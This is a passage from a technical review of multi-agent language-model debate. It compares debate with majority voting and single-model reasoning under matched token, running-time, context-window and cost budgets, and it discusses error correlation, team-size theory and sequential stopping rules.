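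Larger models seem better at resisting peers who give a wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) varied how many of a model's seven peers sided with it against a wrong answer. Models with at least 27 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer 7.1% of the time when they had no allies, and less often with each ally added. Models with up to 4 billion parameters adopted it 27.8% of the time with no allies and 29.2% with one, and the rate dropped sharply only as the allies approached a majority.

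The usual debate prompt may encourage this kind of head count because, as *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) points out, it doesn't tell debaters to find the error in a particular peer's reasoning.

Another problem with same-model teams is that often no debater has the right answer. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, about half of the debaters who were wrong and stayed wrong on their own had no correct peer to learn from. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit when teams of five copies estimated unknown quantities. Debate reduced the spread of their estimates by 93%, but the copies mostly converged on a shared mistake. Their final error was only 2.1% lower than that of one copy, despite 15 times as much generation.

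A different model can supply a correct answer that the others missed, but they still have to recognize it. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) cites a finding by Pappu and colleagues that mixed teams beat their strongest member when correct reasoning is easy to recognize. Wynn and colleagues' results fit this reasonably well. On grade-school mathematics, where a debater can check each step, the vote improved after debate for six of ten teams. On CommonsenseQA, where there is less to check, the vote got worse for all ten.

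According to *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), Pappu and colleagues found that teams left to organize themselves can fail to defer even to a known expert, while other work found that an explicit ranking of reliability can redirect influence. A vote can take reliability into account without a debate. When Ferreira and colleagues weighted each sample by its model's accuracy when answering alone, the vote's lead over the three-model debates grew from 1.04 points to 1.35.

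## Equal thinking tokens and equal running time: two tests that disagree

Most of the experiments above matched methods by the number of calls, if they matched them at all. Because calls vary in length, two studies from 2026 instead compared methods by the work done within each call. Tran and Kiela (*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, 2026) gave every method the same thinking-token budget and found that a single model usually did best. Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) matched methods by estimated running time and found debate slightly ahead of self-consistency.

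Before either study, *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compared seven reasoning strategies with budgets counted in queries and in tokens. According to Tran and Kiela's summary of that paper and later work, many elaborate strategies fail to beat simpler baselines once the budgets match.

### One thinking budget, whole or split

Tran and Kiela tested a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Qwen3 30B, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on questions from FRAMES and the four-hop part of MuSiQue. Each question requires chaining several facts, which the models have to recall because the published prompts contain no supporting documents.

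The single model gets the whole budget in one call, while five multi-agent designs split it across several. In the sequential design, a planner writes a list of steps and workers carry them out in order. A second design gives workers separate subtasks, a third gives them roles such as fact extractor and skeptic, and a fourth has a judge pick from an ensemble of independent answers. In the debate, two debaters answer independently, each criticizes the other's answer and writes an improved one, and a judge picks between the two. This debate has N = 2 and T = 1 and takes five calls, including the judge's. If the four debater calls share 1,000 thinking tokens evenly, each gets 250.

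Tran and Kiela test a limited form of debate. They instruct debaters to output only a final answer, so neither the opponent nor the judge sees any reasoning. Withholding the reasoning lowered accuracy in Du and colleagues' debates. Tran and Kiela also set the temperature to 0 for every design except the ensemble, so two copies of a model with the same prompt should start with nearly the same answer.

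The table gives average accuracy over the two benchmarks. The all-models columns are Tran and Kiela's averages, and the other columns split the same scores by model family.

| Thinking budget | Single, all models | Debate, all models | Single, Qwen and DeepSeek | Debate, Qwen and DeepSeek | Single, Gemini | Debate, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 26.3 | 28.4 | 31.8 | 45.6 |
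| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 32.5 | 28.7 | 45.5 | 47.4 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 34.2 | 29.1 | 49.4 | 48.4 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 34.8 | 31.1 | 49.5 | 49.6 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 35.1 | 32.1 | 50.2 | 51.9 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 50.1 | 51.8 |

Debate led by eight points at 100 tokens, trailed by one at 500, and stayed behind at every larger budget. Tran and Kiela discount the 100-token setting because neither approach produces a useful reasoning trace with so few tokens. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine published comparisons, puts debate 0.2 points ahead on average across all six budgets, but without the 100-token scores debate would be about 1.4 points behind.

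Most of debate's lead at the 100-token budget came from Gemini, and much of it probably reflects unequal budgets. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% alone and 64.9% in debate, but the API counted 84 thinking tokens for the single call and 317 for the debate. Qwen and DeepSeek stayed within the cap, and with them debate led by only two points. At larger budgets these two models did three to five points better alone, while Gemini did slightly better in debate at four of the five budgets. The study's evidence against debate therefore comes mainly from the two open models.

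The methods often used far fewer thinking tokens than the cap allowed. With a cap of 10,000, DeepSeek used 724 per MuSiQue question when it worked alone and 2,506 when it debated. This makes the result worse for debate, because DeepSeek alone scored 38.3% with 412 tokens, while its debate scored 36.0% with 2,506. The single model also left most of its allowance unused, and Tran and Kiela did not use the rest to sample more answers and take a vote. The ensemble comes closest to that, and its average rose from 28.0% at the smallest budget to 42.0% at the largest, where it matched debate.

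The published confidence intervals look too narrow. Qwen's 26.0% on MuSiQue has a reported 95% interval of 26.0% to 27.1%, but ordinary sampling error on the 1,175 questions in the error analysis would give roughly 23.5% to 28.5%. DeepSeek scored nine points lower with debate on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens, which is far too large a gap to be chance. The average gaps at the two largest budgets are less than a point and could easily be due to chance.

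### A budget the API treats as a guide

Google's documentation describes Gemini's thinking budget as a guide, with minimum and maximum values that depend on the model. Tran and Kiela found that neither the budget nor the reported usage reliably measured thinking. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had a budget of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, its reported usage averaged 1,687 thinking tokens, but the thoughts it returned came to only about 359. They were almost the same length with a budget of 1,000. The API may be counting reasoning that it doesn't return.

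Splitting the work into several calls produced more visible thinking for the same requested budget. At 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned about 390 tokens of thoughts per MuSiQue question working alone and about 760 in debate. Tran and Kiela concluded that they could match only the requested budgets. As a partial remedy, they also ran the single model using a longer prompt with instructions to list ambiguities and weigh several interpretations before answering. At the largest budget, this raised Gemini's average from 50.1% to 51.1%, closing just over half of the gap to debate.

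### Can messages hold more than their source?

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect the single model to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C the single model's full context, including its reasoning so far, and M the messages that agents pass to one another. If the agents derive M from C, the data processing inequality gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Summarizing or rewriting a text can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The same goes for errors. Someone who has C could generate M from it and then apply the best possible rule for guessing Y from M, so the lowest achievable error with C is never higher than with M.

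The proof is sound, but it assumes ideal readers with unlimited computation. The number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, so a message reading "89 × 97" adds no information in this sense. The message is still very useful to anyone who can't factor the number. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information relative to what a limited reader can extract. Under that definition, computation such as decrypting an intercepted message can create usable information, so the data processing inequality fails. *Data Checklist* (2024) states more carefully that processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable.

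If the inequality ruled out gains from debate, it would also rule out gains from thinking. A model derives its chain of thought from the question, so the chain can't contain more information about the answer than the question does. Yet in Tran and Kiela's own experiment, the single model's accuracy rose from 29.0% to 42.1% as its budget grew from 100 to 2,000 tokens. The inequality therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from spreading computation over several debaters.

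Debate also fits the proof's setup poorly. The proof requires M to come from the one context C, but each debater generates its own reasoning, which isn't in the single model's context. Debaters also usually still have the question in front of them when they read that reasoning. Voting over independent samples likewise uses generated reasoning that isn't in the single model's context, and it clearly raised accuracy in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a version of the bound for agents that all receive the same evidence, and notes that it doesn't imply whether debate or self-consistency is better at equal tokens.

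The argument is stronger when a worker receives a summary instead of the original material, because the worker can't recover what the summary leaves out, however much computing it does.

### When one context stops working well

The theorem assumes that the single model fully uses its context. Tran and Kiela tested what happens when it can't by corrupting Qwen3's thinking text before the model wrote its final answer, on MuSiQue with a budget of 1,000 tokens. The single model beat the sequential design 24.3% to 21.7% when 30% of the tokens were replaced with random ones, but lost 20.0% to 22.5% when 70% were replaced. Masking 70% of the words also put the sequential design ahead, by about a percentage point. The single model was ahead at the heaviest levels of deletion and of distracting sentences.

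Even the clearest of these reversals is uncertain. With 1,175 questions, a 2.5-point difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points if the runs are independent. Tran and Kiela tested only the sequential design this way, not debate.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, develop the exception into a general model. In a long task, a single agent becomes more likely to fail each step as its context fills up. Fresh agents avoid this but lose something at every handoff, so splitting the work helps once the damage from a full context exceeds the damage from handoffs. They measured both effects on reconciling a ledger one transaction at a time, and predicted that splitting would start to outperform a single agent at a length of about 10. It did so at all three lengths they ran (20, 50 and 100).

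Ordinary debate gets no such benefit, because every debater handles the whole question and the peers' messages make its context longer. Longer thinking by one agent eventually stops reducing its errors, and extra samples stop helping once only shared errors remain. The model's other condition is therefore more relevant: at equal budget, a large number of samples is more accurate than longer thinking if shared errors are less frequent than the errors left when longer thinking stops helping. Tran and Kiela's averages are compatible with this, since the single model gained almost nothing beyond 2,000 tokens, while the ensemble gained almost five points.

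### Running time as the budget

Wunderlich and colleagues tested 34 configurations of self-consistency, self-refinement, debate and mixture-of-agents. The main experiment used Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. They repeated it on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. They used Du and colleagues' protocol for debate.

They estimated the running time from formulas instead of measuring it. A model first processes its input, many tokens at once, and then generates its output one token at a time. Each stage requires arithmetic and the transfer of the model's weights from memory, which run in parallel, so the slower of the two sets the pace. For a model with P parameters of p bytes each, on hardware that performs F operations and moves W bytes per second, and with b requests processed together, the times per token are roughly

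input: 2P/F

output: the larger of 2P/F and Pp/(bW).

Wunderlich and colleagues assume eight A100 processors, 16 requests at a time and half a byte per weight. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this gives about 14 microseconds per input token and 176 per output token. Generating a token therefore takes 12.5 times as long as reading one, which helps debate because it involves so much reading.

Their best debate had four debaters and one round of revision (T = 1, which they count as two rounds). If each message is m tokens long and the question is short, the debaters write 8m tokens and read 16m, counting their own first messages. This takes as much running time as writing 8m + 16m/12.5, or about 9.3m, output tokens. Ten independent samples take 10m, so the debate is slightly faster by this measure, although it processes 2.4 times as many tokens in total. The formulas add up processor time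 and ignore which calls must wait for others, so they don't give the time a user waits for an answer.

The next table shows the best configuration of each method on MMLU-Pro. The last column applies the same calculation to all of them.

| Method | Configuration | Calls | Accuracy | Approximate running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | One answer | 1 | 64.3 | 1 |
| Self-consistency | Ten samples | 10 | 68.7 | 10 |
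| Debate | Four debaters, T = 1 | 8 | 70.0 | 9 |
| Mixture-of-agents | Five models, four layers | 16 | 71.4 | 20 |

Debate's 1.3-point lead over self-consistency is 13 questions out of 1,000. Each score has a margin of error of nearly three points, and for independent runs the standard error of the difference would be 2.1 points. Using the same questions for both methods makes the comparison more precise, but a 13-question lead would be significant at the usual 5% level only if there were at most 44 questions that exactly one method got right. That seems unlikely for a model sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Picking each method's best score also favors debate a little, because it has two settings to vary and self-consistency has one.

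Mixture-of-agents' lead of 27 questions over self-consistency is more convincing, since it would be significant even if there were up to about 190 questions that only one of the two methods answered correctly. Mixture-of-agents took twice as long to run, but self-consistency levels off at around ten samples, so more samples would probably not have closed the gap. A smaller mixture with three models in two layers scored 70.1% with four calls. Wunderlich and colleagues acknowledge the margin of error and argue that the patterns recur across benchmarks, model sizes and neighboring configurations. That is better evidence for the ranking of mixture-of-agents than for a 1.3-point gap for debate.

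### More debaters or more rounds

Adding debaters worked better than adding rounds. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose up to four debaters and then fell. Extra rounds made two-debater teams worse and had no noticeable effect on larger ones. On BBH and with the smaller Llama, extra rounds sometimes helped, but the best debate in every setup stopped after a single revision. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that extra rounds help so little because each one lengthens the debaters' context. In mixture-of-agents, the models in each layer read only the previous layer's outputs, and adding layers kept helping as long as there was one more model than layers.

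Wunderlich and colleagues sorted the questions by how often a single chain of thought solved them, and found that extra compute helped most on the hard ones. Averaged over all the methods, using 15 to 20 times the compute of a single answer raised accuracy by 2.2 points on the easy questions and by 9.0 points on the hard ones, where it started at 8.4%.

Model size mattered more than method. No configuration of the 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 53% on MMLU-Pro, although the largest configurations used more compute than a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter model, which scored 64.3%.

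### Where the disagreement could come from

The two results conflict less than the papers' conclusions do. Tran and Kiela compared debate with one long chain of thought but did not test a majority vote. Wunderlich and colleagues did compare debate with a majority vote, but they did not test a model that thinks at length. Debate could perform worse than one long chain of thought and still perform better than a majority vote over short ones. The studies also differ in several other ways.

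| | Tran and Kiela | Wunderlich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Cap on thinking tokens | Estimated running time |
| Main rival to debate | One long chain of thought | Vote over independent samples |
| What debaters read | Final answers | Full responses |
| Who decides | A judge | Majority vote |
| Temperature in debate | 0 | 0.7 |
| Tasks | Open questions that chain several facts | Multiple-choice questions |
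| Models | Trained to think at length | Not trained to think at length |

The choice of resource probably can't explain the disagreement by itself. A thinking-token budget leaves out the cost of reading, which should favor debate, yet debate lost under it. Counting all tokens in the other study would entitle self-consistency to about 24 samples instead of ten, but its accuracy had already leveled off. (*Think More or Read More?* examines another kind of budget, in which reading and thinking share a fixed context window.)

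Sajjadi Mohammadabadi matched total tokens on 250 MMLU-Pro questions, using Llama 3.1 8B and five debaters with T = 2. Debate scored 1.5 points below self-consistency, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points below to 3.5 above. That interval is compatible with both a moderate loss and the small gain that Wunderlich and colleagues found. A two-layer mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below self-consistency, which clearly conflicts with Wunderlich and colleagues' ranking. Model size doesn't easily explain the conflict, because mixtures also did well in their tests with the smaller Llama.

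There is better evidence that the length of thinking matters. In Tran and Kiela's experiment, debate led when the budget cut the single model off, but lost its overall lead when the model had enough budget to reason. Ferreira and colleagues found that debate also lost its lead on GPQA when they raised the limit on thinking tokens. Debate may therefore compensate for short or interrupted reasoning. Wunderlich and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, so their results can't show whether debate would keep its small advantage with longer thinking.

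The type of question could also matter. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single model and the sequential design both failed on 714 of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions, and on those the right answer appeared in the thinking only about 3% of the time. Debaters can't correct one another when they all lack the same fact, whereas a multiple-choice question at least lists the right answer. Neither study compared the two kinds of question.

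Neither study varied the form of the debate to test its effect on the result. Tran and Kiela's debaters probably started from nearly identical answers and never saw each other's reasoning, so their debate had little chance to correct errors. Running Wunderlich and colleagues' debate on Qwen3 or DeepSeek, and comparing it with both a long chain of thought and a vote, would show how much of the loss comes from Tran and Kiela's design.

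## Debate inside one fixed token window

A thinking-token budget doesn't count the tokens a debater reads. By Wunderlich and colleagues' estimates of running time, reading a token takes about a twelfth as long as writing one. In *Think More or Read More?*, Manh Nguyen, Sunil Gupta and Hung Le (October 2026) count both equally. Each debater has a fixed window of W tokens, which must hold everything it reads and writes. Each extra peer adds a message to the prompt and leaves less room to reason. Their theory predicts how large a team can get before the loss of reasoning room outweighs the benefit of another vote.

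### From room to reason to the best team size

In a team of n copies of one model, each debater's room to reason is

g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c,

where q is the length of the question, m is the average length of a peer's message and c is a small fixed overhead.

The chance that one debater answers correctly depends on that room:

p = p_max · g^κ/(g^κ + g₀^κ).

The curve is S-shaped. Accuracy is close to zero when the token limit is too short for a solution, climbs steeply around g₀, and levels off at the ceiling p_max. A larger κ makes the climb steeper. Nguyen and colleagues fit the curve by capping a single model's output at seven lengths, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. In the four cases they checked, g₀ was within about 15% of the model's median response length, so the curve roughly describes the chance that a solution fits within the limit.

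An earlier theory, Liu, Kong and Pei's *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), describes ability with a power law, which lacks this slow start. In their model, the window limits how many messages fit, but reading them never shortens a debater's reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues tested both curves by leaving out one measurement at a time and predicting it from the rest. The average error was 11.7 points for the power law and 3.6 for the S-shaped curve.

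A vote succeeds if the right answer beats the most popular wrong one. Let w be the error concentration, the share of wrong answers that go to the most popular mistake. The margin of the right answer is then

δ = p − w(1 − p).

To discount shared mistakes, the theory uses the same formula as Liu, Chen and colleagues. If the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, then n debaters are worth

n_eff = n/(1 + ρ(n − 1))

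independent votes, which can never exceed 1/ρ. The index that combines the two effects is

S = δ√n_eff.

S comes from scoring each debater +1 for the right answer, −1 for the most popular wrong answer and 0 for any other. The team's average score has mean δ and variance σ²/n_eff, where σ² is the variance of one debater's score. If the average is roughly normally distributed, the vote is right with probability Φ(S/σ), where S = δ√n_eff and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As long as σ hardly changes with the team size n, the team size with the highest S gives the best chance of a correct vote.

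An invented example has W = 2,048, q = 200, c = 48 and m = 250, with a ceiling accuracy of 0.9, g₀ = 400, κ = 4, w = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3. With four debaters, each has 2,048 − 200 − 3 × 250 − 48 = 1,050 tokens left. Accuracy is then 0.881, and the margin is 0.881 − 0.5 × 0.119 = 0.822. The four debaters provide 4/1.9 = 2.11 effective votes, so S = 0.822 × √2.11 = 1.193. The last column gives S if the debaters never read one another's messages.

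| Debaters n | Room g | One debater's accuracy | Margin δ | Effective votes | S | S without reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 89.8% | 0.847 | 1.00 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| 2 | 1,550 | 89.6% | 0.844 | 1.54 | 1.047 | 1.050 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 89.2% | 0.838 | 1.88 | 1.147 | 1.159 |
| 4 | 1,050 | 88.1% | 0.822 | 2.11 | 1.193 | 1.229 |
| 5 | 800 | 84.7% | 0.771 | 2.27 | 1.162 | 1.276 |
| 6 | 550 | 70.3% | 0.555 | 2.40 | 0.860 | 1.312 |
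| 7 | 300 | 21.6% | −0.176 | 2.50 | −0.278 | 1.339 |

S peaks at four debaters. Adding a fourth debater lowers the debaters' accuracy by about a point, but the extra vote more than makes up for this. Adding a sixth lowers their accuracy by 14 points. With seven debaters, each has 300 tokens and their accuracy falls to 21.6%. The most popular wrong answer then gets 39.2% of the votes, so voting makes the result worse.

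The peak is fairly flat. Recalculating σ for each team size, instead of treating it as constant, would put three debaters just ahead of four. When Nguyen and colleagues made the same change to 140 of their predictions, seven of them shifted by one debater each.

### Why self-consistency starts ahead

The last column of the table shows self-consistency. Each independent sample is given only the question, so it keeps all 1,800 tokens, and S keeps rising with n. In this theory, debate can do better only if reading peers raises a debater's ceiling, p_max, by enough to make up for the tokens that reading uses. In the example, the ceiling would have to rise from 90% to 91.7% with four debaters, 95.4% with five, and an impossible 114.9% with six.

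Nguyen and colleagues tested whether reading a peer's message has this effect. They fixed the token window at 2,048 tokens and compared round 1 accuracy with and without one peer's message. They tested only two models. Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the message, by 2.0 points on grade-school mathematics and 3.8 on MMLU-Pro, while Falcon3 7B did better, by 2.3 and 4.1 points.

The theory puts debate at an unnecessary disadvantage by applying the reduced token space to the first answers too, although debaters write those before reading anything. Debaters could instead use the whole window in round 0, and a vote on those answers would then be the same as self-consistency.

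### The 980 settings

The main experiment used five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and four tasks: grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics, MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA. It tested seven window sizes from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens and team sizes (n) from two to eight, for a total of 5 × 4 × 7 × 7 = 980 settings. Each debate had one round of revision (T = 1) and was compared with self-consistency using the same window and the same n. Debate therefore made 2n calls, compared with n for self-consistency.

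Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 915 of 980 settings (93%). In a paired test on the same questions, self-consistency was significantly better in 57% of settings and debate in 0.5%, with no clear difference in the rest. Debate's significant wins came in only about five settings, which could easily be due to chance across 980 tests.

The size of the gap depends on which teams the average includes.

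| Average accuracy | One model | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 980 settings | 64.5 | 55.0 | 69.3 |
| At debate's best team size for each window | – | 67.8 | 69.4 |

Debate trailed by 14.3 points across all settings but by only 1.6 at the team sizes that suited it best. Many of the other settings are ones nobody would choose. Messages averaged 320 tokens, so each debater in a team of eight had 2,240 tokens of peer text to read, almost twice the smallest window. Every debater had at least 64 tokens to write in, which is rarely enough for a solution. Based on average question lengths, about a fifth of the 980 settings leave debaters with only this minimum.

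Self-consistency's lead over debate disappeared as the window grew. At 1,200 tokens it led by 42.0 points, or by 13.7 excluding the settings at the 64-token minimum. Nguyen and colleagues tested larger windows with Qwen2.5 7B on grade-school mathematics, giving each method its best team size. From 6,000 to 32,000 tokens, the difference ranged from 0.4 points in favor of self-consistency to 0.7 in favor of debate. These differences are within the variation between runs. Both methods scored about 94%, with teams of 13 or 21.

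In the worst setting, eight debaters with a 1,200-token window, Nguyen and colleagues raised the minimum number of tokens guaranteed for writing. Accuracy recovered as the minimum passed g₀, and on grade-school mathematics it was near its ceiling by 512 tokens. This supports the theory's explanation of the collapse, that the debaters lacked room to write. Moving the question from before the peer messages to after them changed average accuracy by less than a point.

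Lack of room doesn't explain every loss. With a 6,500-token window, even eight debaters could each use the full 2,048 tokens allowed per response, as independent samples could. Yet in five of the 20 combinations of model and task, self-consistency was significantly ahead at most team sizes in every window. One of the five was Qwen on MMLU-Pro, where reading a peer's message had lowered accuracy. In such cases, the exchange itself seems to reduce accuracy.

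Falcon's debaters, by contrast, improved individually after reading a peer's answer, but self-consistency still matched or beat its debates in 93 of the 98 settings on the same two tasks. One likely reason is that some of those settings had very little room in the token window. Another is that debaters who read one another's answers give more similar ones, which weakens the vote. The theory doesn't account for this because it uses ρ measured at round 0, before any exchange.

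### Choosing a team size without running a debate

The formulas need only a single model's capped runs and at least three independent answers per question, from which Nguyen and colleagues estimate ρ and w. They judged each way of choosing n by its regret, the points of accuracy it loses compared with the best team size in hindsight. These are the average regrets when every method that needs calibration could spend one or two million tokens on it.

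| How to choose the team size | Average regret |
|---|---|
| The theory | 1.40 |
| The theory with a power law instead of the S-shaped curve | 1.95 |
| Trial debates at every size and window | 3.03 |
| Always one debater | 4.07 |
| Always the largest team | 26.81 |

Trial debates did badly because they use many tokens. The budget covered trial debates on only one or two questions, compared with 26 to 79 questions for calibrating the theory. With 16 million tokens, the best method based on trial debates had a regret of 1.12 points, compared with 1.29 for the theory. The theory's advantage is that calibrating it takes few tokens, and this advantage shrinks when the budget is large enough to try real debates.

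When the window was loose, at 4,500 and 6,500 tokens, always using eight debaters gave slightly lower regret than following the theory. The formulas were less reliable at predicting whether a team would beat a single model. They were right in 81% of the settings, but in only 24% of those for Gemma 3 12B on CommonsenseQA, where they predicted a win about three quarters of the time and no team beat the single model.

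The prediction concerns the best size for a debate. Even at debate's best sizes, voting is 1.6 points ahead, so a user whose answers can be counted would usually do better to take a vote without a debate.

### One number for shared errors

The formula for the effective number of votes uses the same error correlation, ρ, for every pair of debaters and every team size. Nguyen and colleagues found that their estimates of ρ changed by no more than 0.05 across windows or team sizes. The estimates ranged from 0.34 to 0.80, so the 0.3 in the example is optimistic. Even an unlimited team would be worth fewer than three independent votes on any of the tasks, and only about 1.3 for Gemma 3 12B on competition mathematics.

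Panels of different models can be just as limited. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judge models were worth 2.18 independent votes. A second estimate, which doesn't assume equal correlations between judges, gave 2.16, so that assumption made little difference there. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models from different companies judged stocks, and their errors were so strongly correlated (ρ = 0.96) that they counted as 1.03 independent voters.

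Even an exact value of ρ doesn't determine how often a majority is right. *Unanimously Bullish* points out that with three voters, the result also depends on how often all three are right at once. Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time and each pair has a correlation of 0.3. If there are never exactly two voters wrong, then all three are right 26.4% of the time, two are right 50.4% and none are right 23.2%, so the majority is right 76.8% of the time. If there are never exactly two voters right, then all three are right 43.2% of the time, one is right 50.4% and none are right 6.4%, so the majority is right only 43.2% of the time. Both cases have the same accuracy per voter, the same ρ and the same n_eff, so the normal approximation gives them the same majority accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) makes a related distinction between errors that a whole panel shares and errors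 confined to a vulnerable subgroup of judges.

### How much of the debate stays in the prompt

The formula for g assumes that a debater reads only its peers' messages from the last round. Du and colleagues' protocol also keeps the debater's own previous answer in the prompt. Including that answer in the example would take another 250 tokens from every team and move the peak from four debaters to three.

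Further rounds use much more of the window if the prompt keeps every earlier message. With T = 2 and the whole transcript, three debaters would each read six messages in the final round, or 1,500 tokens. That leaves 300 tokens free, the same as in the collapsed team of seven. Nguyen and colleagues tested debate with only one revision, so their experiment doesn't show whether a second round could improve answers enough to justify the extra tokens.

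### When reading competes with thinking

The windows in the main experiment are tiny by current standards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Because those limits add up to the full window, a debater could fill its input allowance with peer messages and lose no room to write. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes an arrangement closer to the theory, in which input, thinking and answers all count toward one window. For most current Claude models, that window is a million tokens and a single response can use at most 128,000, so reading would start to reduce the room for a response only after 872,000 tokens, or about 2,700 messages of the length in the experiment.

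Only the ratio between the lengths matters in the formulas. If every length in the example were 100 times greater, the best team would still have four debaters, in a window of 204,800 tokens. Models that think for tens of thousands of tokens could therefore reach the same limit, but only if their messages were also very long. Debaters can avoid the limit by sharing only a short answer, not their thinking.

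A shared window is realistic for a small model running with little memory, a task whose documents already fill most of the prompt, or a user's cap on the total tokens each debater may process. It doesn't fit a setup where reading doesn't reduce the room for writing. In that case m is effectively zero, and the best team under the theory is the largest one available. Nguyen and colleagues note that Wunderlich and colleagues, who found debate slightly ahead, gave each debater a separate context. But free reading alone would only make debate match self-consistency, so a real lead would also require debaters to learn something from their peers.

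Measuring the budget in money changes the result again, because providers charge less for reading a token than for writing one. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 and $40. At either price, reading a 250-token message costs as much as writing 50 tokens. Setting m to 50 in the example, with everything else unchanged, moves the peak from four debaters to 15. But W limits only what each debater processes, and 15 debaters would cost several times as much as four. The gain in S, from 1.19 to 1.40, may not be worth the extra money.

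Reading more text can also lower accuracy when the window has plenty of room. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though the models could retrieve all the relevant information and the input was well within their windows. The theory has no term for this effect. In a million-token window it would assign almost no penalty to reading peer messages, so using it could lead to teams that are too large.

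## When to stop a debate, and when not to start one

Most of the debates described so far run for the same number of rounds on every question, however easy it is. An adaptive rule can end a debate early or skip it. For example, Bilgin and colleagues tested a stance entropy rule, which ends a debate once enough answers agree. Such a rule needs a signal that predicts whether the current answer is right, or whether another round would improve it.

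### A sequential test for consensus

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrows a stopping rule from the statistician Abraham Wald, whose sequential test chooses between two hypotheses using as few observations as possible. After each round, a judge reads the debaters' latest positions and gives a consensus score s between 0 and 1. Under one hypothesis the debaters have converged, and scores follow a distribution with density f₁. Under the other they haven't, and the density is f₀. After R rounds, the accumulated evidence is

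Λ = Σ log[f₁(sᵣ)/f₀(sᵣ)], summed over rounds r = 1 to R.

Let α be the accepted chance of declaring consensus when there is none, and β the accepted chance of the opposite error. The debate ends with the label "consensus" if Λ reaches log((1 − β)/α) and "no consensus" if it falls to log(β/(1 − α)). With both errors set at 5%, the bounds are ±log 19, or about ±2.94. If Λ is still between the bounds after eight rounds, the debate ends with the label "capped". Morandi counts the first answers as round 1, so this cap is T = 7.

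In the worked example, f₀ is a Beta(3.5, 6) distribution with a mean of 0.37, and f₁ is a Beta(6, 3) distribution with a mean of 0.67. A score s then adds

−0.577 + 2.5 log s − 3 log(1 − s)

to the evidence. A score of 0.85 adds −0.577 − 0.406 + 5.691 = 4.71, which is above 2.94, so the debate stops after one round. A score of 0.70 adds only 2.14, so the debate continues, and a second 0.70 would bring the total to 4.29 and end it. A first score of 0.20 adds −3.93 and ends the debate with no consensus.

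The 5% guarantee assumes that scores are independent from round to round, but debaters build on what they have read. In Morandi's simulations, strongly correlated scores raised the error rates to about 7%, which is still tolerable. The average simulated debate also fell from five rounds to about 2.4, but this is weak evidence of real savings because Morandi chose the score distributions to produce that figure.

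### One benchmark where it saved calls and one where it didn't

The debaters in the real test were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge. Morandi estimated f₁ from debates that ended with the right answer and f₀ from debates that ended with a wrong one, using 40 separate questions per benchmark. So reaching the upper bound was supposed to mean that the debaters had converged on a correct answer. The table compares the sequential rule with a vote on three first answers and with a debate of fixed length (T = 4), on about 200 questions per benchmark.

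| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | Calls per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Vote | 99.0% | 3 | 10.0 |
| GSM8K | Fixed debate | 99.0% | 15 | 42.2 |
| GSM8K | Sequential rule | 97.0% | 4.06 | 12.1 |
| MMLU | Vote | 94.4% | 3 | 12.0 |
| MMLU | Fixed debate | 93.8% | 15 | 52.5 |
| MMLU | Sequential rule | 94.2% | 31.96 | 116.1 |

None of the accuracy differences within a benchmark is statistically significant. On GSM8K, the sequential rule used about a quarter of the fixed debate's calls. But on 98% of questions it stopped at consensus in round 1, before the debaters had read one another's answers. It therefore almost always replaced the debate with a three-call vote and a judge's check, and the plain vote used even fewer calls.

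On MMLU, 99.5% of questions ran to the cap, using about twice the compute of the fixed debate. The average consensus score in the calibration debates was 0.95 when the final answer was wrong and 0.93 when it was right, so a high score added almost nothing to Λ, which rarely reached a stopping threshold. Wald's test takes longest when its observations are least informative. This is sensible if more observations will eventually settle the question, but here it wasted compute. The two calibration averages were enough reason to skip the debate and take the vote.

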